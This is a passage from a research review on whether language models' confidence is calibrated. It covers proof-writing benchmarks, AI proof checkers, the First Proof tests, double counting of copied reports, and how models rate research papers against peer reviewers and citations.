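| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 10.8 | 18.1 |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest errors, but it could get them without distinguishing proofs that pass from those that fail. If a model always states 0% and all its answers fall in one band, its calibration error equals its acceptance rate. For Opus, that would be about 2 points, nearly the same as its actual error. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that its low errors are consistent with stating a confidence near the base rate and don't show that it can identify the few proofs that pass. GPT-5.5's error is larger than its acceptance rate, so it would have had a lower error if it had always stated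 0%.

GPT-5.6 Sol at the xhigh setting has a more impressive result, an error of 4.3 points with 15.6% of its proofs accepted. But two very different models could produce these figures:

- One states 19.9% for every proof. It is 4.3 points too confident in its only band and has an AUROC of 0.5.
- The other states 95.7% for every proof that passes and 4.3% for every proof that fails. It is off by 4.3 points in both bands and has an AUROC of 1.

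A scientist could use the second model, but not the first, to choose which proofs to read. *TCSAlgBench* gives no AUROC or Brier score for these confidences, so the published figures don't distinguish the two models.

The effect of reasoning effort on calibration is also hard to interpret. As effort increased, the error for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 11.7 to 4.3 and then rose to 10.8, while acceptance rose steadily. Some of this may be noise, since each setting was run only once. In a band of 40 proofs that each have a 15% chance of acceptance, luck typically shifts the accepted share by about 6 percentage points.

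The figures limit how overconfident the models could have been on average. The formula for this error implies that a model's mean confidence can't differ from its acceptance rate by more than its calibration error. Mean stated confidence was therefore at most 29% for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort and at most 30% for GPT-5.5. Both are far below the 62% that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol forecast for the open conjectures.

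Perhaps trying to write a proof improves a model's calibration by exposing where it is stuck. Xu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o on science questions, where its estimates were better calibrated when it didn't have to answer at the same time. The two sets of mathematical problems differ too much to settle whether proof-writing helps, because the model had selected the conjectures as ones it could solve but had not chosen the problems in *TCSAlgBench*.

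Acceptance by GPT-5.5 is also only a proxy for correctness. One of the researchers reviewed ten accepted proofs and found all of them correct, but with so few proofs, the error rate could still be as high as about 26%. The researcher didn't review rejected proofs in that check, and if GPT-5.5 rejected some correct ones, models would look more overconfident than they were. Using Opus 4.8 as the judge changed the number of theorems with an accepted proof by at most six for any model, so the two judges agree fairly well overall, though they could share mistakes.

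*TCSAlgBench* also indirectly tests judgments made before an attempt. One procedure broke theorems into smaller claims and chose which to work on partly by GPT-5.5's estimates of how likely each was to be solved. In five runs, it produced accepted proofs of 96 theorems, while a simpler procedure without this search produced 93. With Opus 4.8 as the judge, the first procedure produced 84 and the simpler one 96. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may not be calibrated well enough to pick out promising subproblems.

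Much of the evidence for calibration as a general ability comes from mathematics questions with short answers, but good results on these are a poor guide to calibration on proofs and open conjectures. GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort answers every question correctly on AIME 2026, a school competition, but only about one in nine of its proofs passed in the calibration run.

### Grading proofs and checking one's own

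If a model's stated confidence in its proof is hard to trust, a scientist can ask a model to look for errors instead. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored the worst flaw in each of 30 proofs on a scale from 0 to 10. Reviewers for a machine-learning conference had pointed out a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described the other 13 as correct. Across the 221 possible pairs of one flawed and one correct proof, the flawed proof got the higher score with probability 0.81.

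The instructions prohibited the model from reporting its confidence and required it to quote the faulty passage and explain the error. Higher scores required more evidence that others could check. The result is therefore a ranking without probabilities. It is reasonably good evidence that a current model can rank other people's proofs, but it doesn't test how well a model ranks its own.

Finding most errors is not enough to make a proof trustworthy. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested 11 models as referees on 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, found 77.4% of the issues but found every issue in only 92 papers. Suppose 15% of a model's proofs are right, each wrong proof has one flaw, and a checker passes all the right proofs and misses 22.6% of the flaws. The chance that a proof is right, given that it passed, is

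0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85 · 0.226) ≈ 0.44

Extra checkers help only as far as they catch errors the others miss. All 11 models together missed 10% of the issues in *K2-Horizon*. If the same were true of flaws in proofs, a proof that passed all 11 checks would still have only a 64% chance of being right. This estimate is only an illustration, because some of the issues were overstated claims in a paper's prose rather than mistakes in its mathematics. The average model found 35% of those overstatements, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results, which is a bad sign for research whose conclusions are mostly in prose.

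Checks by the model that wrote the proof are even less independent. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a version of Nvidia's Nemotron trained on olympiad problems checks each of its own proofs 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks are usable and every usable check gives full marks. If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching a particular error, the error would survive 60 checks only 0.2% of the time.

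But a flawed proof will pass every check if the model can't detect the error at all. As with agreement among repeated answers, we can only learn how often proofs that pass are right by comparing the results with outside verdicts. The researchers therefore also had a separate jury of three models grade the proofs.

### Wrong proofs in 2026

The best-documented false claims of proof come from First Proof, a series of tests in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not published. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first ten problems in February. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, public models confidently produced proofs for all ten in the organisers' trials, of which two were correct.

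OpenAI also submitted proofs and said six had a high chance of being correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company later lowered the number to at least five, after experts found an error in one it had been confident about. One failure in six isn't evidence of overconfidence if a "high chance" means about 80%. The claim was also the company's judgment after expert feedback, so it doesn't measure the model's own confidence.

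For the second batch, in June, expert referees graded 39 proofs from four systems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that at least one system solved seven of the ten problems, needing at most minor corrections. The referees repeatedly noticed that the systems wrote out routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps. In some proofs, the systems claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. A reader who takes detail as a sign of confidence would therefore be misled about the steps most likely to fail.

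The third batch, in October, gave systems a reason to act on their doubts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that wrong proofs could score below zero, while blank submissions and partial results that the system acknowledged as partial scored zero. The scale ran from −1 to 1. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a proof with probability q of being right earns an average of

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

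so a system should submit only if q is above one half. One system, Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems. The results appear in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege got three of its five submissions right, GPT-6 Astra got seven problems right and ProofCouncil got nine.

Siege's success rate on the problems it submitted was above one half, as it should be, but nobody knows how it would have done on the others.

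OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 could have been a much larger test. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 372 solved problems out of about 4,000 that the company gave to its agents, a success rate of about 9% if all the solutions are right. But OpenAI has published no data on which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't compare forecasts or stated confidence with the results.

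The instructions may also have discouraged the model from expressing doubt, since they told it to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open" (thezvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). If OpenAI had asked for a probability before each attempt and published all 4,000, researchers could have studied around 370 successes instead of nine.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

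Even if a conjecture has been open for decades, once someone has a complete proof, others can check it without waiting for an event or running an experiment. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can do most of the checking. Researchers can then compare a model's confidence with the result and, with enough results, recalibrate it.

Even in mathematics, it can be hard to check whether an answer is correct. Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai* says that some of the proofs submitted for the first batch were nearly impossible to vet. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts are more than 100 pages long, and only 127 of its 372 solved problems came with formal proofs. The three manuscripts that OpenAI had withdrawn by the time thezvi wrote came from a group without formal proofs.

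A computer check also covers only the formal statement, which may not match what the mathematicians meant. In the study of 100 conjectures, Lean accepted the model's answers to both questions that were missing a condition. The researchers had other models translate the Lean statements back into English and compare them with the originals. In one early draft, this revealed a missing condition. Without it, an assumption would have been impossible to satisfy, and the theorem would have been vacuously true.

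A failed attempt to settle a conjecture provides less information about calibration than a successful one. It tests a model's forecast that it would solve the problem, but if the model also gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true and found neither a proof nor a counterexample, that probability remains untested. In the conjecture study, 75 problems were still open at the end, and they are probably harder than the ones that were resolved.

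## Whether confidence follows evidence or the popularity of an opinion

When nobody has proved or refuted a claim, a model's probability for it depends largely on what people have written about it. Their writing contains evidence, meaning observations and arguments that are more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. It also shows the claim's popularity, or how many people assert it and how often.

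Well-supported opinions are usually popular, because good evidence convinces people. But an opinion can become more popular than its evidence warrants when a few well-known researchers adopt it early and others repeat it. If the argument from missing answers is right, a model's confidence in such an opinion will follow its popularity.

### When popularity is evidence

Popularity is legitimate evidence for a claim when many people judged it independently and had some means of being right. Suppose each person who reports on a claim is right with probability r. Each independent report in its favour then multiplies the odds that it is true by

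r / (1 − r)

If r is two thirds, each report doubles the odds. Starting from even odds, five independent reports give odds of 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or 97%. If the last four reports only retell the first, they add no evidence, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. A reader who counts reports without checking where they came from would say 97% in both cases.

Independent reports support a claim only if each is more likely than not to be right. If r, the chance that a report is right, is one half, each report multiplies the odds by 1, so even a thousand independent reports leave the odds unchanged. Opinions about AI systems that don't exist yet may be close to this case, because nobody has had feedback on similar predictions.

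People's opinions can also depend on one another without copying, in one form that economists call an information cascade. Suppose researchers announce their views in turn, and each has private evidence that points the right way two thirds of the time. The first two go by their own evidence and favour the claim. The third has evidence against it, but the odds are still 2 · 2 · ½ = 2 to 1 in favour, so the third agrees too. Everyone who follows is in the same position. After a hundred researchers have agreed, their statements contain only the first two people's evidence, which supports a confidence of 80%.

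Ignoring this kind of overlap causes overconfidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, combined 16 reports in each of 300 test cases. When each report had its own evidence, the uncertainty ranges contained the true value 93% of the time, whether or not the method accounted for where the reports came from. When all 16 relied on one piece of evidence, ranges calculated as if the reports were independent contained the true value only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for ranges that accounted for the shared origin.

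Copying is common in the kind of text that models learn from. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Some of the links were false matches, but the search also missed copies of articles outside the sample.

Experiments on popularity measure three things: how strongly a text associates well-known names, how many sources in a prompt agree, and how often an opinion appears in the training text. Only the last directly concerns a model's confidence on unsettled questions.

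### Well-known names

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all now old, who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They counted the Wikipedia pages that mentioned both the subject of the question and the model's answer, as a rough measure of how often the training text linked them. They compared this count with the model's confidence, measured by token probability.

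Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the number of pages that mention both the subject and the answer. For GPT-3.5, the rank correlation was 0.50 on films and 0.66 on songs, after controlling for how well known the subject and the answer each were. For the other five models, it was 0.18 to 0.27 on films and 0.14 to 0.46 on songs. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family showed the effect as strongly as smaller ones. The effect disappeared on basketball questions, where very few pages mention both a player and a birthplace.

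This link between popularity and confidence is partly reasonable. When GPT-3.5 named the right director, a median of nine pages mentioned both the director and the film, compared with two when it named the wrong one. Adding popularity measures to the models' confidence cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.356 to 0.050. Popularity is evidence here because people who write about a film usually know who directed it.

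But someone who mentions a film and its producer on the same page isn't claiming that the producer directed it. These results concern associations between names, so they can't show how a model treats a popular opinion.

### Agreement shown in the prompt

Most other experiments put the evidence or the opinions in the prompt. In 2023 Xie and colleagues found that models tended to side with the answer that more pieces of evidence supported. In 2024 Wan and colleagues found that models judged web pages mainly by their relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references. The models in both studies are long out of date.

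Later work measured confidence as well as answers. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with passages that all contained the right answer but differed in strength. The stronger passages cited a reputable source, gave more detail, reported recent findings or described a controlled experiment. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger, but their accuracy and calibration did not always improve.

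So stated confidence responds to signs of good evidence, but a model could respond to such signs without judging whether the evidence supports the answer. In another test, Kim and colleagues gave the models school mathematics problems with worked solutions whose steps conflicted with the correct ones. GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o did somewhat better, with its confidence falling from 0.92 to 0.88 as its accuracy fell from 24% to 17%.

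Models weigh other people's opinions fairly well when told in the prompt how reliable those people are. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a task adapted from research on information cascades. Each model got one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, along with the reliability of each, which was enough to calculate the correct probability. In a medical version, each clue or adviser was right two thirds of the time. When the correct probabilities were 67%, 80% and 89%, the models' mean confidence was 66%, 77% and 86%.

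In a legal version, where each clue or adviser was right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers more than 1.55 times the correct weight and the private clue only 0.81 times. Their mean confidence was still close to correct, at 57%, 61% and 68% instead of 55%, 60% and 65%. However, the correct figures assume that the advisers are independent, so the experiment doesn't test whether models discount advisers who follow one another.

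In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. This label was the only information the models had about the group's reliability, and the group's answer was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when all nine members of a group had given it, alongside their error rates when the prompt mentioned no one else.

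| Questions | Nine experts wrong | Nine language models wrong | No opinions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgments | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

Nine experts had a large effect, but nine language models had a much smaller one, about the same as friends had. Models followed the experts most often on moral judgments, the questions most like a contested debate. On those questions, though, a "wrong" answer is only one that differs from the data set's label.

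Following the experts isn't necessarily a mistake. For Llama 3.3 on the reading questions, nine wrong experts raised the log-odds of their answer by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. If each expert is right 70.8% of the time and they judged independently, nine of them justify exactly that, since

(0.708 / 0.292)⁹ ≈ 2,900

The experts in the experiment were right only half the time, but a model can't infer that from one prompt, nor can it infer whether the nine experts had read the same article. A shift this large is reasonable only if the experts reached their answers independently or were individually much more reliable.

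### Double counting

A model that treats several reports from one source as independent counts the same evidence more than once. Metales and colleagues tested for this with 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. With one news report in the prompt, Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims. With three identical reprints from different outlets, it accepted 90%. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, went from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 64% to 76%, but the change was not statistically significant.

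The researchers then added a note that the three reports were reprints of one wire story. The note had no significant effect on phi4 or Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the claims altogether, and also rejected true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, because discounting the copies alone should have returned its acceptance rate to about 64%, the rate for a single report.

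Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted every false claim when three outlets reported it in different words. Different wording is weak evidence that the reports are independent, because a journalist or a language model can easily rewrite a story without checking it.

These were older models making yes-or-no decisions. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested current models and compared their probabilities with exact answers. In each of 2,976 artificial cases, two sources gave three reports each about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always right or wrong together). The prompt fully explained how the reports were generated.

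Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their combined 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to sources whose reports agreed. In the table, weight is the number of independent reports that three agreeing reports from one source count as. The last two columns convert the weights into probabilities, starting from even odds.

| Correlation | Correct weight | Haiku's weight | Correct probability | Probability at Haiku's weight |
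|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 86% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 74% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 69% | 79% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 65% | 86% |

In the last row, the second and third reports contain no new evidence, but Haiku weighted them as if they were almost fully independent. Two open models made the same error more strongly, with weights of 3.38 (Qwen2.5) and 5.51 (Gemma 3). GPT-6 Luna erred in the opposite direction, often repeating the starting probability. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, so the difference may be due to reasoning as much as to the models themselves.

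Telling a model to use only one report from each source does not always reduce error. The instruction reduced Haiku's mean squared error by 0.030 when the reports were fully correlated, but it increased the error of Opus and Sol by 0.044 when the reports were independent, because it made them discard useful evidence. Ignoring the second of two papers from the same laboratory may also discard useful evidence, even though that paper adds less than one from another laboratory would.

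Opus and Sol got their strong results on prompts that contained everything needed to calculate the answer. In an exploratory follow-up on 998 of the cases, the prompt described the correlation only in words. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 319 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 before. The drop is only weak evidence of double counting, because no reader could calculate the exact figure from a verbal description. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus gave an agreeing source a weight of 1.86, slightly more than the correct 1.70.

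Shared evidence is usually even harder to detect in a research literature, because the reader has to work out which papers depend on the same data. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, studied this problem in medicine, where several papers often report on one trial. They asked models in separate calls to identify reports from the same trial and to combine the evidence. According to Shao and colleagues' summary of the results, models that recognised a shared origin did not always use that information. A model may therefore correctly tell a scientist that two papers share a data set, but still count them as two confirmations in its conclusion.

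What a model learned in training can also affect how it treats evidence in the prompt. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that models adopt an error from an outside source more often when it matches an answer they already consider plausible. If a popular opinion is already plausible to the model, a weak report in its favour could influence the model more than an equally weak report against it.

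### Opinions repeated in the training text

A direct test of whether popularity drives confidence would change how often an opinion appears in the training text while keeping the evidence for it the same. None of the experiments above does this. Two others come closer by changing the training text, but both use factual claims rather than opinions.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining existing models on text in which between 10% and 100% of the statements about a fact were false, then measured whether each model preferred the true or the false version. According to Metales and colleagues, preferences switched to the false version much more often as its share increased. This is good evidence that the share of statements in the training text matters. But the text contained only competing assertions, so we can't tell whether strong evidence for the less common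 one would have prevented the switch.

Metales and colleagues found little effect of repetition in their own training experiment. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on a simulated news stream in which each false claim appeared once and then in ten copies. The model absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it accepted each claim for training only once. But the training procedure also replayed accepted claims later, so the model could see even those claims more than once. The researchers also measured which answer the model preferred, not how confident it was.

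Results from prompts may not carry over to training. When three reprints appear side by side in a prompt, a model can compare them and detect that they are identical. In pretraining, the reprints usually appear at different times, and each one makes the same answer slightly more likely. Developers can delete duplicates before training, but this works poorly for opinions that people restate in their own words. The copy detector that Metales and colleagues used found 92% of lightly edited reprints and none of 600 articles that language models had reworded.

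Corrections are a related problem, because a retracted finding may have been cited for years, while the retraction appears only in a short notice. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a small model, OLMo 3, confidently repeating a claim that later work had invalidated. One example can't show how often this happens or whether popularity was the cause.

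There is therefore almost no direct evidence on popular opinions. The results from prompts fit the intermediate view best, since confidence often rises with stronger evidence but repetition can make it too high. Current models with reasoning do better than this when the prompt explains how the reports are related, which favours the general view. Neither finding covers opinions that a model has absorbed from thousands of texts.

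Comparing a model with human opinion doesn't fill this gap. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) tests recommendations that have no known right answer by checking whether they survive repeated sampling, rewording, more specific circumstances and related situations. People tended to agree more on recommendations that passed more of these checks, and this relationship was significant for six of seven models. The result supports the test where human agreement is a good guide, but a model that simply repeated the most popular opinion could produce the same result. Asking several models has a similar weakness, because they often share errors.

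### A test with overturned opinions

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by using questions on which the majority later turned out to be wrong. For example, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. Researchers could ask a model trained only on text from before 1946 how likely the idea was to be true. The model should give it a low probability if its confidence follows popularity, and a higher one if its confidence follows evidence, because matching fossils and rock formations on different continents supported the idea.

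This test doesn't work on a current model, because the model's training data includes the outcome of the debate. Telling the model to answer as someone from the past is not enough to fix this. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that such prompts give convincing results, and concluded that only pretraining on text from the period guarantees answers free of later ideas.

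The test also needs questions on which the majority was right. As with *Humanity's Last Exam*, selecting only questions that the majority got wrong would make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose researchers collect 100 questions, that 80% of the writing on each favoured one answer, and that later work upheld that answer on 70 of them. A model that uses popularity as its confidence would give the majority answer a probability of 0.8 every time, so it would be overconfident by 10 points and have an AUROC of 0.5.

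A model that follows evidence might assign a confidence of 0.9 to 50 of the majority answers, 45 of which survived, and 0.5 to the other 50, 25 of which survived. This model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.74. Popularity can't explain why its confidence tends to be higher for the answers that survived, because popularity is the same on every question.

Suitable models are starting to appear. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on text from 1700 to 1913. They also list Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text ends at dates between 1913 and 1946, and other families with yearly cut-offs from 2000 to 2024, which could be used to study more recent reversals. But the tests they describe for their own model cover language ability and knowledge of historical events, and don't compare its confidence with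 scientific opinions that later changed. It is unclear whether anyone has made that comparison.

A good result would be convincing only if no later text had leaked into the training data. Talkie-1930, a larger model meant to know nothing after 1930, correctly identified who was US president in 1936. A poor result might only mean that the model was too weak to judge the evidence. The 1913 model answered 27.9% of a set of difficult school science questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

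A controlled training experiment would avoid the leakage. Researchers could invent a scientific dispute and write four versions of its literature, combining strong or weak evidence for a hypothesis with support from 20% or 80% of the writers. They would then train a separate copy of one model on each version and ask each copy how likely the hypothesis is. Comparing the copies would show how much evidence and popularity each affect confidence when the other is held fixed. They could also add a version in which the 80% had all relied on one early paper. The model should be less confident after training on that version than on one in which the same number of writers had each run their own experiment.

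## Judging the quality of research

A scientist may also ask a model whether a paper is sound or an idea is worth pursuing. Such judgments have no answer key, so researchers compare models' ratings with imperfect measures of quality: reviewers' scores, acceptance decisions, citations, replications and retractions.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%.

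This inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict a decision. In 2021, the second committee had a 49% chance of accepting a paper that the first had accepted, and a 15% chance of accepting one that the first had rejected. A forecaster who knew one committee's decision and used these probabilities to predict the other's would have a Brier score of 0.155 and an AUROC of 0.67. Always stating the overall acceptance rate would give a Brier score of 0.176, so even knowing the decision of a whole expert committee only modestly improves predictions of another's.

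To explain the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once leniency is removed, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share. The shared half may reflect something other than merit. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by counting references.

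The 2021 organisers also asked authors for the probability that their own papers would be accepted. The median answer was about 70%, but the conference accepted 26% of submissions. Authors were therefore very overconfident about how reviewers would judge their papers, even though they knew the work best.

### Model scores and reviewers' scores

In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, rated 11,513 submissions to another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2025, from their titles and abstracts. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the reviewers' average scores. A single reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the average of the others. Because reviewers' scores are noisy, even a perfect measure of the quality they all see would have a correlation of only about 0.82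 with their average scores.

The model's ratings were also too high. In a smaller sample of 232 papers, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, they were 2.1 points too high on a ten-point scale, and 97% of them were between 6 and 8. With 6 as the pass mark, the model would have rejected only 4% of the papers that reviewers scored below 6.

This seems to fit the intermediate view, that the ranking carries over but the level doesn't. To test how much a correction would help, Huang and Zhou moved the pass mark on the full set until the model rejected the right share of papers. Agreement with reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.004 to 0.112. But the decisions were still less accurate than rejecting every paper, which would have been right 59.5% of the time. The model's ranking was too weak for a better level to make it useful for screening papers.

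How high a model rates papers also depends on its instructions. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), the model rated 95.8% of rejected papers high enough to count as acceptable. It gave most papers an 8, but when told to be a tougher reviewer, it gave 73% of them a 6.

Newer models do better at predicting acceptance. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUROC of 0.71 on 504 submissions to ICLR 2026. That is close to the 0.67 for one NeurIPS committee's decisions predicting another's, although the comparison favours the model because its graded scores contain more information than a yes-or-no decision. After Platt scaling, the acceptance probabilities from all three models in the study had better Brier scores than a constant probability.

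In the same study, Claude's scores were closer to the human reviewers' average than another human reviewer's scores were. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, Claude got 0.882 and the human reviewer got 0.835. Scores near the middle do well on this measure, so the result doesn't show that Claude is the better judge. For example, if papers had average scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 equally often, a reviewer who gave every paper 0.5 would still get 0.93.

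Models have more trouble picking out the best papers than telling accepted papers from rejected ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, but did not separate papers chosen for talks from those shown as posters. Human committees also agree little on which papers are best. Among the NeurIPS 2021 papers that two committees reviewed separately, one committee chose 29 for talks or similar honours and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were chosen by both.

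*PRISM* (2026) found models less able to judge research than these studies did. Only human reviews predicted acceptance, while model reviewers applied nearly the same standard to every paper. *PRISM* compared scores for separate aspects, such as novelty, which may explain part of the difference in findings. Using acceptance as the test also favours human reviewers, because the conference based its decisions on their reviews.

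### Merit and taste

A model can agree with reviewers without recognising good research, because it may have learned what reviewers like. Suppose a reviewer's score is the sum of a paper's merit and its appeal to reviewers' taste, and that these are independent and vary equally. A model that measures only merit has a correlation with the score of

1 / √2 ≈ 0.71

and so does a model that measures only taste, although its ratings have no relation to merit. Better agreement with reviewers wouldn't tell a scientist which of the two models they had.

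Models that judge research appear to respond to features other than merit. Huang and Zhou describe an experiment by Baumann and colleagues in which an automated rewrite raised AI reviewers' scores on 60 papers, though it mostly changed the style and added no new experiments. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes another experiment, in which ChatGPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions. In simulated reviews in *LLM-REVal* (2025), papers written by models beat papers written by people in 66% of pairings and lost in 26%, though this alone doesn't rule out that the model-written papers were better.

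Models also seem to gain little from reading a whole paper. According to *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025), ChatGPT's scores for journal articles correlate with expert scores about as well when it sees only the title and abstract as when it sees the full text. The paper concludes that the scores are "pattern-based guesses rather than genuine evaluations". An abstract rarely shows whether an experiment lacked a necessary control, so a model that relies on the abstract can't detect many of the flaws that make research wrong.

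### Citations as a later outcome

Later outcomes can separate merit from taste only if taste doesn't affect them. Taste does affect citations, because researchers cite work on fashionable topics more often and acceptance at a major conference brings a paper more readers. If merit, taste and luck contributed equally to citations, the merit-only and taste-only models would each have a correlation with citations of 1 / √3 ≈ 0.58.

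Even human reviewers' scores can be a poor guide to citations. Among 414 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014, the correlation between scores and citations seven years later was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, it was 0.22. For the accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are then more likely to cite. If so, the reviewers' confidence reflected the clarity of the paper rather than the accuracy of the review.

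Huang and Zhou tested how well GPT-4o-mini predicted 17 months of citations for 126 of the ICLR 2025 papers they studied. They tried five ways of using the model. The table shows the three that predicted citations best, along with the human scores. The last column shows how much of the correlation was left after they controlled for the reviewers' scores.

| Rating | Correlation with citations | After controlling for reviewers' scores |
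|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.568 | – |
| Model, five papers at a time | 0.380 | 0.304 |
| Model, comparing pairs of papers | 0.308 | 0.140 |
| Model, one paper at a time | 0.238 | 0.090 |

In the last column, only the 0.304 is statistically significant. When the model rated five papers together, its ratings contained some information about future citations that the reviewers' scores didn't. Memorisation can't explain this, because OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, before the conference's submission deadline. But the model read only abstracts, so it may have recognised popular topics instead of good research.

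The best method also depended on how quality was measured, even with the same model and conference. Rating one paper at a time agreed best with reviewers on the 232-paper sample but was the worst of the three methods at predicting citations. This supports the view that good results hold only for a given set of questions.

In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b predicted citations better than human reviewers did. Its scores had a correlation of 0.21 with citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for the reviewers' scores. But papers with five years of citations may well be in the model's training text, along with later papers that cite them, so its scores could partly reflect memorized information about which papers became influential.

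### Replication and retraction

Replication is a better test of merit, because a repeated experiment is less affected by how much people liked the original paper. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) examined prediction markets in which scientists bet on whether studies would replicate. The market prices were a good guide to which studies replicated but were too optimistic overall, which fits the intermediate view.

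There is less evidence on models. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 14 studies that other researchers had already tried to replicate, 9 of them successfully. They had each model simulate the participants and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original finding. The best model had an F1 score of 77%, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. If successful replications count as the positive cases, always predicting success would have scored 78%.

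Models can also check a paper by redoing its analysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a model reanalysed the data from 180 published studies and produced a usable estimate for 169. It reached the original study's qualitative conclusion in 80% of these, but its estimate of the effect size closely matched the original in only 24%. This kind of check tells us more than a rating from the abstract because it can reveal that a conclusion doesn't follow from the data, though it can't show whether a new experiment would give the same result.

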